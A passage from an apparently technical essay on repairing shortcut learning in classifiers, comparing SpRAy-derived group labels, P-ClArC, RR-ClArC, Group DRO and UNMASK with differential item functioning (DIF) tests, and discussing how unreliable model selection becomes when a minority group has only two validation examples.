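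SpRAy recovered the groups almost perfectly for the squares. For blond hair, where the shortcut was gender, it gave no usable labels in either version. In one set of smiling faces, it assigned 30 images to a minority group that had ten members, and only six of the 30 belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew most of the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have obtained the same labels.

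Some of the unwanted clusters may have reflected further shortcuts that nobody had planned, but the researchers couldn't check without labels for them. Among the tissue samples, SpRAy grouped images with a black bar across them, which happened to occur only in healthy tissue. In the blond-hair data, it grouped faces by background colour.

On the five data sets where SpRAy's labels were good enough to use, using them instead of correct labels lowered average group accuracy from 69.6% to 65.7% for deep feature reweighting, from 77.6% to 74.3% for P-ClArC, and from 79.1% to 75.8% for RR-ClArC. Group DRO lost less than a point. The losses would presumably have been larger on the data sets where SpRAy failed.

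### Choosing a model with two examples per group

Most repair methods have settings, such as which layer to change, and developers choose the settings that do best on validation data. If a minority group has only two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the average accuracy across four groups by 12.5 percentage points.

Suppose a developer tries 50 settings and tests each resulting model on two images from the minority group. If every model has 40% accuracy on that group, each has a 16% chance of classifying both images correctly, so about eight of the 50 will get a perfect score. A much better model, with 80% accuracy on the group, has a 36% chance of getting at least one image wrong, in which case the developer may choose a worse model instead.

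In Delzer and Bender's experiments on one version of the blond-hair data, P-ClArC did best on the validation data when applied at the first layer, but best on the test data at the sixth. On the follicle data with SpRAy's labels, they describe the choice among the best 20 versions of RR-ClArC as basically random. Group DRO was steadier, probably because they had only one of its settings to tune, which left fewer versions to compare and so fewer chances for a bad one to look good.

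The study doesn't include Just Train Twice or GEORGE. Both would face the same problem whenever developers choose their settings on so few examples.

### How these methods compare with DIF tests

Each group in Waterbirds combines a label with a background, so comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water holds the true label equal, as a DIF test does. But worst-group accuracy is only the accuracy on the lowest-scoring group, so it doesn't measure the gap between groups. A model that is right on 90% of every group has no DIF by background, while one that is right on 99% of waterbirds on water and 90% of those on land has an odds ratio of 11, yet both can have a worst-group accuracy of 90%.

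Neither figure shows which feature is responsible. Group DRO changes the whole network, so a developer may get a better model without learning what was wrong with the old one. A DIF test of individual features can locate the fault but does not fix it.

Protecting the named groups also does little for an unnamed group inside one of them. A model that correctly classifies 90% of the 642 waterbirds on land could still misclassify every bird in a subgroup of 64, such as birds in flight.

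DIF tests could supply the groups that the training methods need. An analyst could test each feature against recorded facts or candidate slices, select the groups in which a feature behaves differently at the same label, and refit the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each combination of group and label. None of the methods above does this, but UNMASK, whose rules for finding cues in text were described earlier, does something similar with a different test. For each cue that passed Fisher's test and, in most cases, the editing test, Ravuru and Srivastava form one group for every combination of label and presence or absence of the cue, then refit the last layer on equal numbers from each group.

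They tried this on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, where the test groups combine toxicity with eight identities that a comment may mention. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa, without any identity labels in training. An earlier study reached 70.1% using human-labelled groups. UNMASK's rules in effect recovered six of the eight identities, all except "male" and "female". On the MNLI sentence pairs, refitting BERT's last layer lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and didn't make the model more robust.

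Fisher's test misses cues whose meaning changes only among rare inputs, and groups from a DIF test could cover these cues too. The analyst would need separate data for finding the groups, refitting the model and checking the result, because a group chosen for its many errors will seem to improve partly by chance.

The group would often be too small for these methods to work well. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 75% takes 16 members. If a group has only that many, and half of them are positive, a balanced set for refitting the last layer has eight inputs for each combination of group and label, or 32 in total. Delzer and Bender's refits with sets of that size raised average group accuracy by a mean of only 3.4 points, partly because they reused memorised images. A developer who finds a fault in such a small group will probably have to collect or generate more examples from it before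 any of these methods can fix the fault.
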